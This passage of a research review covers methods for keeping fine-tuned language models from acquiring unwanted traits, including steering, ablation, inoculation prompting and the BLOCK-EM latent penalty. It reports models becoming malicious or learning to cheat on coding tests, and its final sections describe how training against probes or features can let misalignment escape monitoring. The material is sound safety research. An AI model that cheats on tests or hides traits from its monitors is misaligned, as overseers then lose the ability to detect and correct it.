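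Before training, the model answered 6% of the questions about the new facts correctly, because it could guess a few from older knowledge. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 93% but also made the model hallucinate more. Chen and Arditi then increased the strength of each steering method until the hallucination score returned to its original level of about 20 out of 100. This took a coefficient of 1.25 for preventative steering and 2.0 for subtraction at inference.

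At these matched settings, the model answered 79% of the questions correctly with preventative steering and 37% with subtraction. Of the 87 percentage points that ordinary fine-tuning had gained, preventative steering kept 73 (about 84%) and subtraction kept 31 (about 36%). Subtraction also lowered the MMLU score considerably, while preventative steering left it almost unchanged.

This comparison is fairer than Tang and colleagues' because both methods started from the same training data and reached the same level of hallucination. The difference in accuracy is also large. One plausible reason is that a vector for making things up overlaps with a general tendency to state facts, so subtracting it at inference would make the model state fewer of the facts it had learned.

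The experiment covers one model, one trait and one set of facts, and the comparison depends on a hallucination score from only 20 questions. The accuracy test measures whether the model can repeat a fact in answer to a direct question, not whether it can use the fact in reasoning or recognise when the fact is out of date. The preventative method also eliminated about one in six of the additional correct answers, which might be unacceptable to a company that fine-tunes a model mainly to teach it facts.

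### Training data that do not teach the trait

Because a harmful lesson can be hard to spot in customers' data, a company that sells fine-tuning might want to steer every run as a precaution. Chen and Arditi tested whether this would do harm. They fine-tuned the same Qwen model on medical questions with correct answers, and separately on the model's own answers. The second dataset is the cleaner test because training a model on its own answers should hardly change it, so any change must come mostly from the vector.

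Without steering, neither dataset made the model more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucinate. With steering at all layers, the evil score stayed at zero, the sycophancy and hallucination scores fell from their original levels to about zero, and the MMLU score barely changed.

The simplified example above predicts this fall. If fitting the data requires a score of 1 and steering adds 4, training pushes the model's own score down to −3. Preventative steering therefore changes the model even when the data wouldn't have strengthened the trait. Less sycophancy is probably welcome, but a hallucination score near zero could also mean that the model has become reluctant to state things it knows. MMLU wouldn't detect this because it is a multiple-choice test, which supplies the possible answers.

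Chen later reported another small test on the correct medical answers, using an evil vector at a coefficient of 3, which was strong enough to eliminate the evil trait when the medical answers contained mistakes. The MMLU score was 72.4 before fine-tuning, 68.8 after fine-tuning without steering and 72.3 with it. Steering did not stop the model from learning to give better medical advice, since the rate of mistaken advice fell from 12% before training to 4% afterwards with or without it. However, Chen described the experiments as preliminary, and malice has little to do with medical knowledge. A vector for a trait more closely related to the task, such as confidence, might interfere more.

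Kaczér and colleagues provide some independent support. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Averaged over five runs, the share of exactly correct answers rose steadily with the steering coefficient, from 40.7% without steering to 48.9% with an evil vector at a coefficient of 5. They don't know why, but suggest that the vector might reduce overfitting. Steering made little difference to the scores when they taught the model arithmetic in which the operators had exchanged meanings, so that + might mean ×.

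These tests suggest that an evil vector is unlikely to badly disrupt ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The model may still change in other ways, as Tang and colleagues found that preventative steering can alter how often a model refuses harmful requests.

### When the model generates its own training data

Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, so steering can also change the training data. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each task several times and gives each attempt a reward. It computes each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. It then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If one of four attempts succeeds, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the advantages are about 1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. If all four fail, every advantage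 is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

When a model trains on its own attempts, a steering vector can be added while the model writes them or while training computes the gradient from them. Adding the vector only during writing can have the opposite effect to preventative steering and strengthen the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained student models, without steering them, on number sequences generated by a steered model. Within 1,000 training steps, the students' activations had shifted in a direction similar to the steering vector, even when that vector was random. A developer who sampled attempts with a vector for evil and removed it before the update might therefore teach the model to be evil.

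Applying the vector at both points avoids this mismatch, but the model then has to practise the task while the vector pushes it towards bad behaviour. Poor attempts earn little reward, which may be why Kaczér and colleagues' model failed to learn mathematics when they applied an evil vector during reinforcement learning.

Other researchers have used vectors in reinforcement learning to teach desired behaviour. Chen, Vyas and colleagues adjust the advantages of incorrect attempts using a direction that separates them from correct ones, without changing the activations. The model can then still learn from a group in which every attempt fails.

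Vector-steered policy optimization (VSPO), which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *VSPO*, deliberately uses the mismatch between steered sampling and unsteered training. The vector represents a wanted behaviour, such as explaining a solution at an expert's level. To build it, a stronger model rewrites 200 of the trained model's answers in two opposite styles, and the researchers average the difference in activations. During training, the model attempts each problem under several steering strengths β, for example −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. Each attempt earns

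reward = task reward + w·β

where w sets the importance of the behaviour. With w = 1, a correct answer with β = 0.3 earns 1.3, while an equally correct one with β = −0.3 earns 0.7. GRPO then updates the unsteered model, which learns to produce the more expert answers without the vector.

VSPO helps most when the wanted behaviour is rare, because ordinary sampling rarely produces an example to reward. In one test with misleading claims in the prompts, the untrained Qwen3-4B model answered correctly 23.6% of the time. Many groups of attempts contained no correct answer, so ordinary GRPO gave the model little to learn from. Steering towards independent reasoning produced more correct attempts, and accuracy after VSPO reached 64.2%. On a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, VSPO raised the expertise score of the model's explanations from 26.3 to 64.3, whereas GRPO with an added reward for expert-level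 answers reached 30.6. Accuracy was also higher with VSPO, at 75.4% compared with 63.5%.

The steered attempts were probably easier to learn from because they stayed fairly close to what the unsteered model would have written, closer than attempts produced by prompting or rewriting. The developers also proved, in a simplified model with a fixed set of possible answers, that VSPO needs fewer updates than GRPO if steering favours the best answer strongly enough. That condition matters in practice because the behavioural part of the reward depends only on β, not on the text. If the vector failed to produce expert explanations, or produced something else as well, VSPO would still reward the attempts with the strongest steering.

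## Why removing and adding can have the same effect

CAFT removes the direction for an unwanted trait during training, while preventative steering adds it, yet either method can leave the final model with less of the trait. A toy model shows when the two methods have the same effect.

### A toy model

In a simplified model, the network is a stream of two entries, and fine-tuning learns a single vector δ that starts at zero and is added to the stream. The training data are easiest to predict when the total change to the stream is T + e, where T = (1, 0) stands for the task and e = (0.6, 0.8) for the trait. The loss is the squared distance from that target. Both vectors have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6, so the task and the trait overlap. Ordinary fine-tuning learns δ = T + e = (1.6, 0.8), which includes the whole trait.

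Steering with strength α makes the total change δ + αe during training. The loss reaches zero when this equals T + e, so the model learns

δ = T + (1 − α)e

With α = 1, this is exactly the task. A negative α, which steers away from the trait during training, makes the result worse. For example, α = −1 gives T + 2e. This may explain why the misalignment rate roughly doubled when Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from misalignment while training it on bad medical advice.

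Under ablation, no gradient reaches δ along e, so δ stays at zero there and fits the data as well as it can in the other direction:

δ = T − 0.6e = (0.64, −0.48)

The trait is gone, but so is the part of the task that lay along e. The task component (the first entry) is therefore 0.64 instead of 1.

Steering gives the same vector when 1 − α = −0.6, or α = 1.6. At this strength, the added vector supplies both the whole trait and the part of the task that points in the same direction, so the weights learn neither.

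| Training | Learned δ | Score of δ along e |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 |
| Steering, α = 0.5 | (1.3, 0.4) | 1.1 |
| Steering, α = 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| Steering, α = 1.6 | (0.64, −0.48) | 0 |
| Ablation | (0.64, −0.48) | 0 |

Steering with α = 1 recovers the task perfectly but leaves a score of 0.6 along e, because the task itself has that score. A developer who raised α until the score reached zero would lose part of the task without any benefit. If T and e were perpendicular, both methods would give T at α = 1, with a score of zero along e.

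The match at α = 1.6 also depends on how much of the trait the data contain. If the target were T + 3e, ablation would still give (0.64, −0.48), but steering with α = 1.6 would leave T + 1.4e.

The methods also differ if the model has the trait before fine-tuning starts. Suppose δ starts at e instead of zero. With steering, δ still ends at T + (1 − α)e, because no other vector fits the data. Ablation leaves the original e in place, since no gradient acts on it, and the trait returns when the developer switches the projection off. Grant and colleagues have good evidence for the prediction about steering. They trained a Qwen model on openly evil answers, then trained it further on the same data. Steering with a coefficient of 2 during the further training left its evil score 61 points lower than without steering. Stronger steering removed more, from 8.9 points at a coefficient of 0.5 to 88.4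 at 9, and each coefficient removed about as much of the existing trait as it prevented in a fresh model.

### A second direction for the same trait

A real model may have several directions that produce the same trait. Suppose the stream has a third entry and there is a second trait direction, f = (0, 0, 1). Suppose also that the later layers show the trait in proportion to the sum of the strengths along e and f, and that the data are easiest to predict when this sum is 1. We can leave out the overlap with the task, which doesn't matter here. Ordinary training then raises both strengths to 0.5.

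If the developer deletes just e, only the strength along f counts toward the sum, and training raises it to 1. The finished model then has the whole trait. If the developer instead steers along e with α = 1, the sum is 1 from the start, so there is no error to correct and neither strength grows.

Ablation therefore has to cover every direction that training could easily use, while steering needs only one vector that produces the trait. The inoculation adapters of Riché and colleagues, which supply the trait through added weights instead of a vector, provide some evidence for the claim about steering. They keep this adapter attached and frozen while a second one learns the task, then discard the first. An inoculation adapter trained on unrelated text suppressed the trait about as well as one trained on the same user messages as the task data. If the adapter had to reproduce the exact change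 that the task data would have caused, training it on the same messages should have worked better.

Steering works only if the later layers already turn the added vector into the trait. Grant and colleagues ran into this with Qwen3-4B, which refused to play an evil character in nearly all of 1,000 attempts. The vector computed from those attempts separated refusals from ordinary answers, and steering with it gave no protection. They then computed a vector from Qwen3-4B's activations on evil answers that a larger model had written. Adding this vector at inference did make the model evil, and adding it during training cut the evil score from 90.4 to 42.2.

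### Two effects in one deletion

Deleting a direction changes the activations passed to later layers and also blocks part of the gradient during backpropagation. In an online comment, Casademunt described a later experiment that separated these effects in the Qwen and Mistral models from the original work. One version subtracted the projection from the activations but treated it as a constant when computing the gradient, so the full gradient passed through. This amounts to steering with a vector that changes at every token. The other version left the activations unchanged and removed the direction only from the gradient.

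In one model, changing only the activations worked almost as well as full CAFT, and blocking only the gradient did not work. In the other model, changing only the activations left about as much misalignment as ordinary fine-tuning, while blocking only the gradient recovered most of CAFT's benefit. Casademunt called the reason for the difference an open question.

Whether removing and adding have the same effect may depend on where the model starts. The toy stream began at zero, but a real model's activations already have some score along the deleted direction, and deletion sets that score to zero. Suppose the score is normally −3 and the data would be easiest to predict at −1.4. Zero is more of the trait than is needed to fit the data, so any gradient that gets through pushes the weights away from the trait. In this case, deletion has the same effect as preventative steering. Now suppose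 the score is normally +3 and the data would be easiest to predict at 4.6. Zero is then too little of the trait, so the gradient pushes the weights towards the trait, and deletion can help only by blocking that gradient.

Grant and colleagues' measurements suggest that the first case can occur. On evil training text, their original Qwen model scored an average of −22.9 along the evil direction, and ordinary fine-tuning raised that score by 5.7. Setting it to zero would have raised it four times as much. Casademunt's models and directions were different, so these measurements can't establish what happened in either of those models.

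Blocking only the gradient leaves two ways to learn the trait. The model can use another direction, or its later layers can learn to respond more strongly to the score already present. Full CAFT prevents the second, because a weight that multiplies zero receives no gradient. Grant and colleagues tried something close to the gradient-only version on openly evil data, removing the gradient along the evil direction at every layer but leaving the activations unchanged. The evil score was 89.6, against 90.0 for ordinary training. They found their direction by prompting, whereas CAFT's directions come from what fine-tuning changed. Perhaps blocking the gradient helps only if the blocked directions include those that training would have used.

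### Adding something other than the trait

Adding a vector or an adapter might instead work because any disturbance that is present in training and absent afterwards hinders learning, or because the model learns to show the trait only when the disturbance is there. If so, it shouldn't matter much what the developer adds.

Riché and colleagues tested this by replacing their adapter with each of two frozen controls. The first had random weights, scaled to the same overall size. The second was trained on the wrong trait, such as writing in capitals when the unwanted trait was misalignment from risky financial advice. Across the nine setups, the random adapter gave much the same results as ordinary fine-tuning. The irrelevant adapter suppressed the unwanted trait in several setups, but significantly less than the right one did, and it also reduced the wanted trait. The researchers suggest that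 training had made both traits partly dependent on the adapter's presence.

Grant and colleagues' results with steering vectors support the same conclusion. When they trained the model with a random vector as long as the evil vector, its evil score was 98% of what it reached without steering. With a sycophancy vector of the same length, it was 95%. They ran similar controls for inoculation prompting, in which the developer asks for the unwanted trait in the training prompts and drops the request at deployment. Adding an irrelevant fact about bananas or the Eiffel Tower to the prompt left 97% of the trait on average. But when the prompt asked for sycophancy, the final evil score ranged from 12.1 to 84.0 depending on the wording.

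A general disturbance therefore can't explain most of the protection. But a prompt requesting flattery nearly eliminates malice, which is hard to explain if only supplying the trait matters, unless that prompt also made evil text more likely.

### Less pressure to learn

The usual explanation for all these methods is that training puts less pressure on a model to learn a trait that something else already supplies. Training changes the weights to reduce error, and if the vector, adapter or prompt already leads the model to predict the trait in the data, little error remains to be reduced.

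Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, give this idea a simple mathematical form. For any trait that a judge can score,

change in the trait = k × (level that best fits the data − level that the prompt elicits before training)

The left side of the equation is the change measured without the prompt. The factor k is the share of the learned change that remains when the prompt is removed. Suppose a model scores 10 for brevity, a score of 80 fits the training data best, and a prompt asking for brevity raises the untrained model's score to 70. With k = 1, training with the prompt adds only 10 points, so the trained model scores 20 without it. Training without the prompt would have added 70. For a single trait, the equation is the same as the toy model's steering formula, with the prompt in place of αe.

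They tested the formula on GPT-4.1 mini, scoring eight traits under each of four combinations of training data and prompt. In the 32 comparisons, k was consistently close to 1, though slightly lower when the changes were large. When a prompt elicited more of a trait than the data contained, training reduced the trait, as the formula predicts.

The same experiments show that this method can also keep a model from learning a trait we want. One dataset was playful and brief. When the training prompt asked for brevity, the model learned almost none of it, but became almost as playful as it would have with ordinary training. Another dataset was empathetic and playful, and asking for playfulness prevented the model from learning either trait. Playful answers tend to be warm, so the prompt also supplied much of the empathy. In the toy model, this corresponds to adding e + 0.5T instead of e, which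 leaves only half the task to learn. The harm comes from a vector or prompt that contains some of the task, and not from the overlap between T and e, which does no harm to steering at α = 1.

If this explanation is right, prompts that elicit more of the trait should also protect better against learning it. Wichers and colleagues found this pattern in four settings, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. A fifth setting is harder to explain. None of their prompts made the Qwen 2 base model cheat on coding tests before fine-tuning, yet training with them still reduced how much the model learned to cheat from a dataset full of cheating. Unrelated prompts did much worse. The base model had not yet learned to follow instructions, so the prompts may have begun to work only as training taught it to follow them.

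Loss measurements partly support the explanation. Riché and colleagues found that attaching the inoculation adapter lowered the loss at the start of task training in most setups. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, evil prompts lowered the average loss on evil text from 3.70 to 3.36. The evil vector at a coefficient of 2 raised it to 3.97, about as much as a random vector did, but only the evil vector protected the model.

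The toy model accounts for this reasonably well. The starting loss with steering is the squared length of T + (1 − α)e. It falls from 3.2 without steering to 0.64 at α = 1.6, then rises, exceeding the loss without steering beyond α = 3.2. "Less pressure" is the wrong description past the minimum, because the vector then supplies too much of the trait and training pushes against it. Grant and colleagues saw this reversal. The loss was lowest at a coefficient of about 0.75, and near that point the gradient along the evil direction switched from strengthening the trait to weakening it.

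### Where the toy model fails

In the toy model, a trait is a score along one direction, but the real trait is evidently more than that. A coefficient of 1 is already past the point of lowest loss, so in the toy model, training should push the trait down, but Grant and colleagues' model still learned most of it. With a coefficient of 2, the finished model scored 7.0 lower along the evil direction than the original model, but its answers were far more evil than the original's, which are hardly ever evil. Much of the trait must have entered the weights in some other way.

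Geometric overlap can't explain protection across traits either. The dot product of two vectors is the same in either order, so under the toy model, if an evil vector protects against sycophancy, a sycophancy vector of similar length should protect equally well against evil. But Grant and colleagues' evil vector reduced learned sycophancy much more than their sycophancy vector reduced learned evil. Protection depends on how the later layers respond to a vector as well as on the vector's direction. Grant and colleagues could predict the asymmetry before training by measuring how each vector changed the gradient, which depends on those layers.

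The toy model also reproduces the data perfectly at any coefficient. With α = 100, it learns T − 99e. But when Grant and colleagues trained a real model with a coefficient of 100, its score along the evil direction fell to −862 and its output was gibberish. The toy model also can't explain why moderate coefficients kept their model from learning to write in capitals.

The toy model also omits something more basic, the input. It adds the same δ whatever the user asks, so it can't represent the difference between giving bad medical advice and being malicious in general. It can show why a model might not learn a trait, but not why steering sometimes removes the broad version and leaves the narrow one, as happened with a coefficient of 1 in Kaczér and colleagues' medical experiment.

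The gradient measurements do not explain the hallucination results. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the hallucination vector clearly reversed the gradient along its own direction, which should have protected the model, but the model still learned most of the trait. In Qwen3-4B, the gradient pointed away from hallucination without steering, yet ordinary training still taught the model to hallucinate.

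## Penalising the growth of chosen features

CAFT and preventative steering both change the model's activations during training. A developer can instead leave the activations alone and add a loss term that penalises strengthening the features behind an unwanted trait. BLOCK-EM, which Ustaomeroglu and Qu introduced in February 2026, does this for 20 SAE latents during fine-tuning. The developer has nothing to switch off at deployment, so the finished model runs under the same conditions as in training.

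### Finding latents that control misalignment

The search for latents uses two models, the original and a copy that ordinary fine-tuning has made misaligned. In the main experiments, the original was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with 32 layers, and the copy had been trained on incorrect financial advice. An existing SAE splits the output of layer 20 into about 131,000 latents. Testing each one would take too long, so the search narrows them down in three stages. It adapts a procedure that Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used on GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and uses their 44 test prompts, which are meant to draw out many kinds of bad behaviour.

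The search first runs both models on the 44 prompts and averages each latent's activation over all tokens. It then keeps the 250 latents whose averages are most elevated in the misaligned copy and the 250 whose averages are most reduced.

Some of these latents will have changed without affecting the model's behaviour, so the second stage tests them by steering. For a latent that rose, the researchers measure "induction" by adding its direction to the original model and counting how many answers become misaligned. They measure "repair" by subtracting the direction from the misaligned copy and counting how many answers recover. For a latent that fell, they swap the signs. A latent that raises misalignment in the original from 0% to 20%, and lowers it in the copy from 40% to 25%, would score 20 + 15 = 35. About 40 latents from each group go through to the last stage.

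A single steering strength is too weak for some latents and too strong for others, and a strong enough push along almost any direction makes a model's answers incoherent. The third stage therefore tries a range of strengths for each latent and records its effect at the strongest setting that leaves no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Without this limit, a latent could appear to repair the misaligned copy by making its answers incoherent. The 20 latents with the best results form the final set. For the main experiments, Ustaomeroglu and Qu required both effects and then ranked by repair alone, though ranking by the sum of the two effects worked about as well.

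Protecting latents that fine-tuning weakens may help because some of them belong to the model's helpful-assistant character and hold misalignment back. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* suggests this explanation after examining the 1,000 latents that fell most after training on bad advice. BLOCK-EM's own results are consistent with it. Penalising only the rises or only the falls gave weaker protection than penalising both, and randomly swapping the labels for rising and falling latents weakened the protection substantially.

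### The one-sided penalty

During fine-tuning, a frozen copy of the original model processes the same text as the model in training. This provides a reference activation rₖ for each chosen latent at each token, to compare with the current activation zₖ. Training then minimises

L = L_task + λ × (average over reply tokens of [Σ max(0, zₖ − rₖ)² + Σ max(0, rₖ − zₖ)²])

The first sum covers the latents that rose in the misaligned copy, and the second covers those that fell. The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty.

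For example, two latents from the first group might each have a reference value of 0.30 at some token. If fine-tuning raises one to 0.32 and lowers the other to 0.28, the first contributes 0.02² = 0.0004, which becomes 0.4 after multiplying by λ = 1,000, and the second contributes nothing. A penalty on changes in either direction would penalise both latents equally.

This makes BLOCK-EM less restrictive than CAFT. If one of the latents represents sarcasm, the model can still use it on a sarcastic text as much as it did before, whereas a projection would delete it there too. Because the difference is squared, very small increases add little to the penalty. A rise of 0.005 in the example would add only 0.025, a sixteenth of what the rise of 0.02 adds. The method requires one extra forward pass through the frozen model for each batch of training data.

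### Keeping the narrow lesson

Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned Llama on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice for one epoch, using LoRA. They then tested it on 29 general prompts that had not been used to choose the latents. Two judge models rated the severity of any misalignment from 1 to 5, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored 4 or 5. The original model's misalignment rate was 0%.

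Without the penalty, 40% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. With λ = 10³ this fell to 21%, with almost no increase in incoherence. With λ = 10⁵ it fell to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent, a category that also includes off-topic and absurd answers. Even if every incoherent answer were counted as misaligned, the total would be only 14.8%, so the penalty did much more than turn misaligned answers into incoherent ones.

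The test is strict because the intended task is harmful. The model must keep giving bad financial advice while behaving well everywhere else, so a method that makes the model better behaved across the board will fail, as Nadaf's projection seems to have done. Llama kept giving bad financial advice across a wide range of penalties, and its training loss rose only modestly.

The researchers also applied the method to six other datasets: bad health, legal, career, educational and car-maintenance advice, and code with security holes. At λ = 13,000, misalignment fell by an average of 93% relative to ordinary fine-tuning, incoherence rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the trained task fell by 4.14% in relative terms. For example, a model that gave bad advice on 80% of questions in its field would instead do so on about 77%.

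Wang and colleagues' results suggest how a model could learn one of the two lessons without the other. In GPT-4o, the latent that most strongly controlled misalignment was one they call "toxic persona", because it is most active on the speech of morally dubious characters. Steering with it made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate. If Llama has similar latents, blocking them could remove the malice without stopping the model from giving wrong answers about pensions.

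Larger sets of latents may do even better, though the figures for the best set are unreliable. Ustaomeroglu and Qu report in one place that penalising 42 latents at λ = 10⁴ improved performance on the trained task by 40.37%, and in another that it did so by 24.65%. Their figures for misalignment and incoherence at this setting also differ.

### Freezing the later layers

The penalty applies at layer 20, so its gradient reaches only the weights up to that layer. The ordinary loss still updates layers 21 to 32, which could learn to work around the constraint. When the researchers froze those layers, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% and incoherence stayed near its original level, even at λ = 5 × 10⁴. The model still learned to give bad financial advice. Much of the incoherence in the unfrozen runs may therefore have come from the later layers adapting to a constrained input, and freezing them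 seems a simple improvement.

Moving the penalty to layer 32, where no later layer could work around it, made the method much less effective. The researchers had to use an SAE made for a slightly different version of Llama at that layer, which may explain part of the drop. Layer 32 is also so close to the output that it may mostly handle the choice of the next word, with little of the general character left to block.

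### Do the chosen latents matter?

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised 20 latents picked at random, misalignment did not fall. This is a weak control, because most latents are inactive on most tokens, so a random set would rarely incur any penalty. A more informative control penalised the 20 latents that had changed most in the misaligned copy, chosen without the steering tests. Fine-tuning does move these latents, yet penalising them only partially reduced misalignment, so the steering tests must have improved the selection.

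Misalignment also fell as the number of penalised latents grew from 1 to 20, with a sharp drop at around 13. The three latents added just before the drop had little effect on their own, which suggests that the trait depends on a group of latents and can persist through the others when only a few are blocked.

Training on the other six datasets penalised latents found with financial advice alone, so the 93% average also tests whether those latents transfer. Latents found with health advice also reduced misalignment from financial advice. The full procedure worked on two smaller models as well, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each with its own SAE and latents.

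The transfer is surprising because Drake and Eberstadt, and Li and colleagues, found evidence that different harmful datasets produce quite different misalignment directions. One explanation may be that the datasets involve different mixtures of the same features. For instance, Wang and colleagues found that obviously bad advice activated latents for sarcasm, while subtly bad advice activated one for understatement. A set of 20 latents can cover several mixtures, and including an unneeded latent does little harm because the one-sided penalty applies only if training moves that latent in the penalised direction.

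### Comparison with four other methods

Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared BLOCK-EM with inoculation prompting, preventative steering, steering at inference time, and a KL-divergence penalty. They varied the strength of each method and averaged the results over the six datasets. At similar performance on the trained task, BLOCK-EM removed more misalignment than any other method.

For the same reduction in misalignment, the KL penalty hurt performance on the trained task more than BLOCK-EM did, because it discourages every departure from the original model, including the bad advice that the model is supposed to learn. BLOCK-EM restricts only 20 of 131,000 latents.

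The comparison with the other methods is harder to judge. The researchers had a strong incentive to tune BLOCK-EM well, and the alternatives are sensitive to details such as the wording of an inoculation prompt or the choice of layer and vector for steering. BLOCK-EM also used more information about the trait, because the researchers chose its latents by their effect on answers to 44 prompts drawn from the same earlier studies as the 29 test prompts. As expected after this selection, it did somewhat better on the 44 prompts than on the test prompts. CAFT, the method most similar to BLOCK-EM, was not among the four alternatives.

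### Misalignment returns with longer training

All these results come from one epoch of training. When the researchers trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. After two epochs with λ = 3,000, about 32% of answers to the test prompts were misaligned. Nadaf's projection remained effective for two epochs, though with a different model and dataset.

The penalty stayed near zero throughout the longer training. The model had therefore not simply accepted the cost of strengthening the chosen latents. Ustaomeroglu and Qu consider three explanations:

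- The latents changed their meaning. Fine-tuning might alter the model's representations until the fixed SAE no longer measures what it did at the start.
- The model switched to other features at layer 20 or earlier, which the 20 latents do not cover.
- The layers after layer 20 learned to produce the misalignment without help from the blocked features.

They have good evidence against the last explanation. Misalignment still returned when they froze layers 21 to 32, so changes in those layers were not necessary for it to return. They also used activation patching, which replaces some of one model's activations with another's during the forward pass. At each new token, they replaced the misaligned model's state at layer 20 with the original model's state on the same text. The later layers kept their fine-tuned weights, yet misalignment fell to 0%, with no incoherent answers and only 2% refusals.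 If those layers could produce misalignment on their own, it should have persisted.

Another patching experiment is less convincing. The researchers replaced the activations for the prompt only, one layer at a time, and found that patching earlier layers reduced misalignment more. But a change at layer 5 affects the prompt's representation at many more layers than a change at layer 30 does, so earlier patches would probably have had a larger effect wherever the misalignment arose.

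Neither experiment distinguishes between the two remaining explanations, because both explanations place the cause at or before layer 20. The researchers argue against a change of meaning by pointing out that the SAE still reconstructed the activations well after longer training. This is weak evidence, because *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which studied models trained repeatedly on their own output, found that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee equally useful features. Training the SAEs further largely restored their reconstruction of the activations, but in one family of models, information about the tasks had become less concentrated in individual latents. A better check on BLOCK-EM would be to steer the newly misaligned model along the original 20 latents and see whether they still control its behaviour.

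A switch to other features has more direct support. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their search on the newly misaligned model, they found 20 latents with an average score of 14 for induction and repair combined, compared with 24 for the original set. Blocking these latents along with the original ones kept misalignment consistently lower when the long training was repeated. The toy model of incomplete ablation predicted the same kind of switch. Some change in the meaning of the latents may have contributed, but it would not explain why blocking the new ones helped.

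A developer might avoid the problem by stopping training sooner. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, saved checkpoints while training models on insecure code and looked for the last one that was not significantly more misaligned than a model trained on secure code. In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, the models had learned 93% of the task on average by that checkpoint. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 93.3% after 8 of 40 steps, and its alignment then got much worse.

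Early stopping works less well when the task resembles the trait. In Schreiber and Goldstein's medical experiments, it could avoid the unwanted spread of untruthfulness in only 67% of cases, and most of BLOCK-EM's datasets consist of bad advice. Early stopping also requires a test that detects the trait, and a checkpoint without a statistically significant difference may still be slightly misaligned. The two methods could work together, since BLOCK-EM suppresses misalignment best early in training, when the model is learning most of the task.

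### Can a penalised feature still serve as a warning?

Features that control a trait are also useful for detecting it. Wang and colleagues found that the activity of the toxic persona latent distinguished all their misaligned versions of GPT-4o from the aligned ones. The latent became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the models still scored 0% for misalignment on the main behavioural test. That test began to detect misalignment when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The latent also became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. This model had become more deceptive but also scored 0% on the main test. The researchers suggest using such features as an early-warning system.

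Training against a feature may make it unreliable for monitoring. In BLOCK-EM's long runs, the penalised latents stayed at their original levels on the training text while a third of the model's answers to general questions became misaligned. A developer who watched only those latents on that text would have seen no sign of the misalignment.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a forum discussion, applies this warning to Goodfire, a company that wants to use such tools to shape training. One participant argues that blocking the parts of an update that researchers understand moves the training pressure to the parts they don't, so the developer may end up with a model that is just as bad and harder to inspect.

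Goodfire replies, in effect, that this depends on how the tool is used. It argues that many attempts fail because they work against what gradient descent is teaching the model, and proposes to shape what the model learns from each example instead. This argument is somewhat persuasive. If the model can fit the data well without the trait, a small penalty may be enough to steer training towards the harmless solution, and a hidden version of the trait would reduce the loss little further. If the data reward the trait itself, training will keep strengthening any version that the penalty misses. BLOCK-EM's datasets fall between these two cases, because a model can learn to give bad financial advice without becoming malicious, but Soligo's work suggests that general misalignment is easier to learn.

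Experiments with probes give some idea of how serious the danger is. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a trait is present. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on toxic online comments while penalising it whenever a fixed probe detected toxicity, much as BLOCK-EM penalises latents. They measured the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random toxic response higher than a random harmless one.

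The probes had an AUC of 0.974 after ordinary fine-tuning and between 0.942 and 0.958 after training against them, so the model perhaps learned to evade them slightly. New probes trained on the finished model reached 0.957 to 0.973, about as good as without the penalty. But the penalty hardly worked, lowering the share of toxic responses only from 38% to 35%, and the experiment used only one training run. A penalty that suppressed the trait strongly might lower the probes' AUC more.

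Probing still worked well after training when Wehner and Fritz used probes only to choose which of two responses the model should prefer. Training this way reduced toxic responses from 23% to 14 or 15%, and new probes reached an AUC of at least 0.926. When an ordinary text classifier chose the responses instead, new probes reached only 0.770. One reason probing still worked may be that no gradient passed through the probe, so training had no direct signal for how to change the activations it read.

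*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested stronger pressure by using probes as the only source of feedback on harmfulness. The experiments started with two models that readily comply with harmful requests. With fixed probes, the training penalty fell to zero because the activations crossed the probe's boundary without much change in behaviour. The models remained harmful, scoring above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers kept updating the probes during training, harmful answers became much less common. The models still rarely refused, and one answered a question about how to make a bomb with a recipe for a chicken dish that it described as "bomb".

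The results don't suggest that repeatedly updating the probes is more dangerous, although it could teach the model to hide the trait from every probe of that kind. New linear probes distinguished harmful from harmless answers with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models. However, these figures come from labelled answers in an existing dataset. They show that the model still represents harmfulness when it reads harmful text, not that probes can detect harm in the answers it produces.

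BLOCK-EM resembles the fixed probes in that its latents and SAE never change during training. A developer could keep some latents out of the penalty to use for monitoring, or search for new ones after training, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu did. But their search relied on prompts that already exposed the misalignment, and an early warning has to come before anyone knows which prompts would expose the problem. Wang and colleagues ranked latents without misalignment prompts, using only how much each latent's activation rose on the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were in the top 100 out of 2.1 million, so someone reading the list might have noticed them. However, their model was trained without a penalty, and training with one may move the trait into features that are harder to recognise.

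## Choosing which parameters learn from which data

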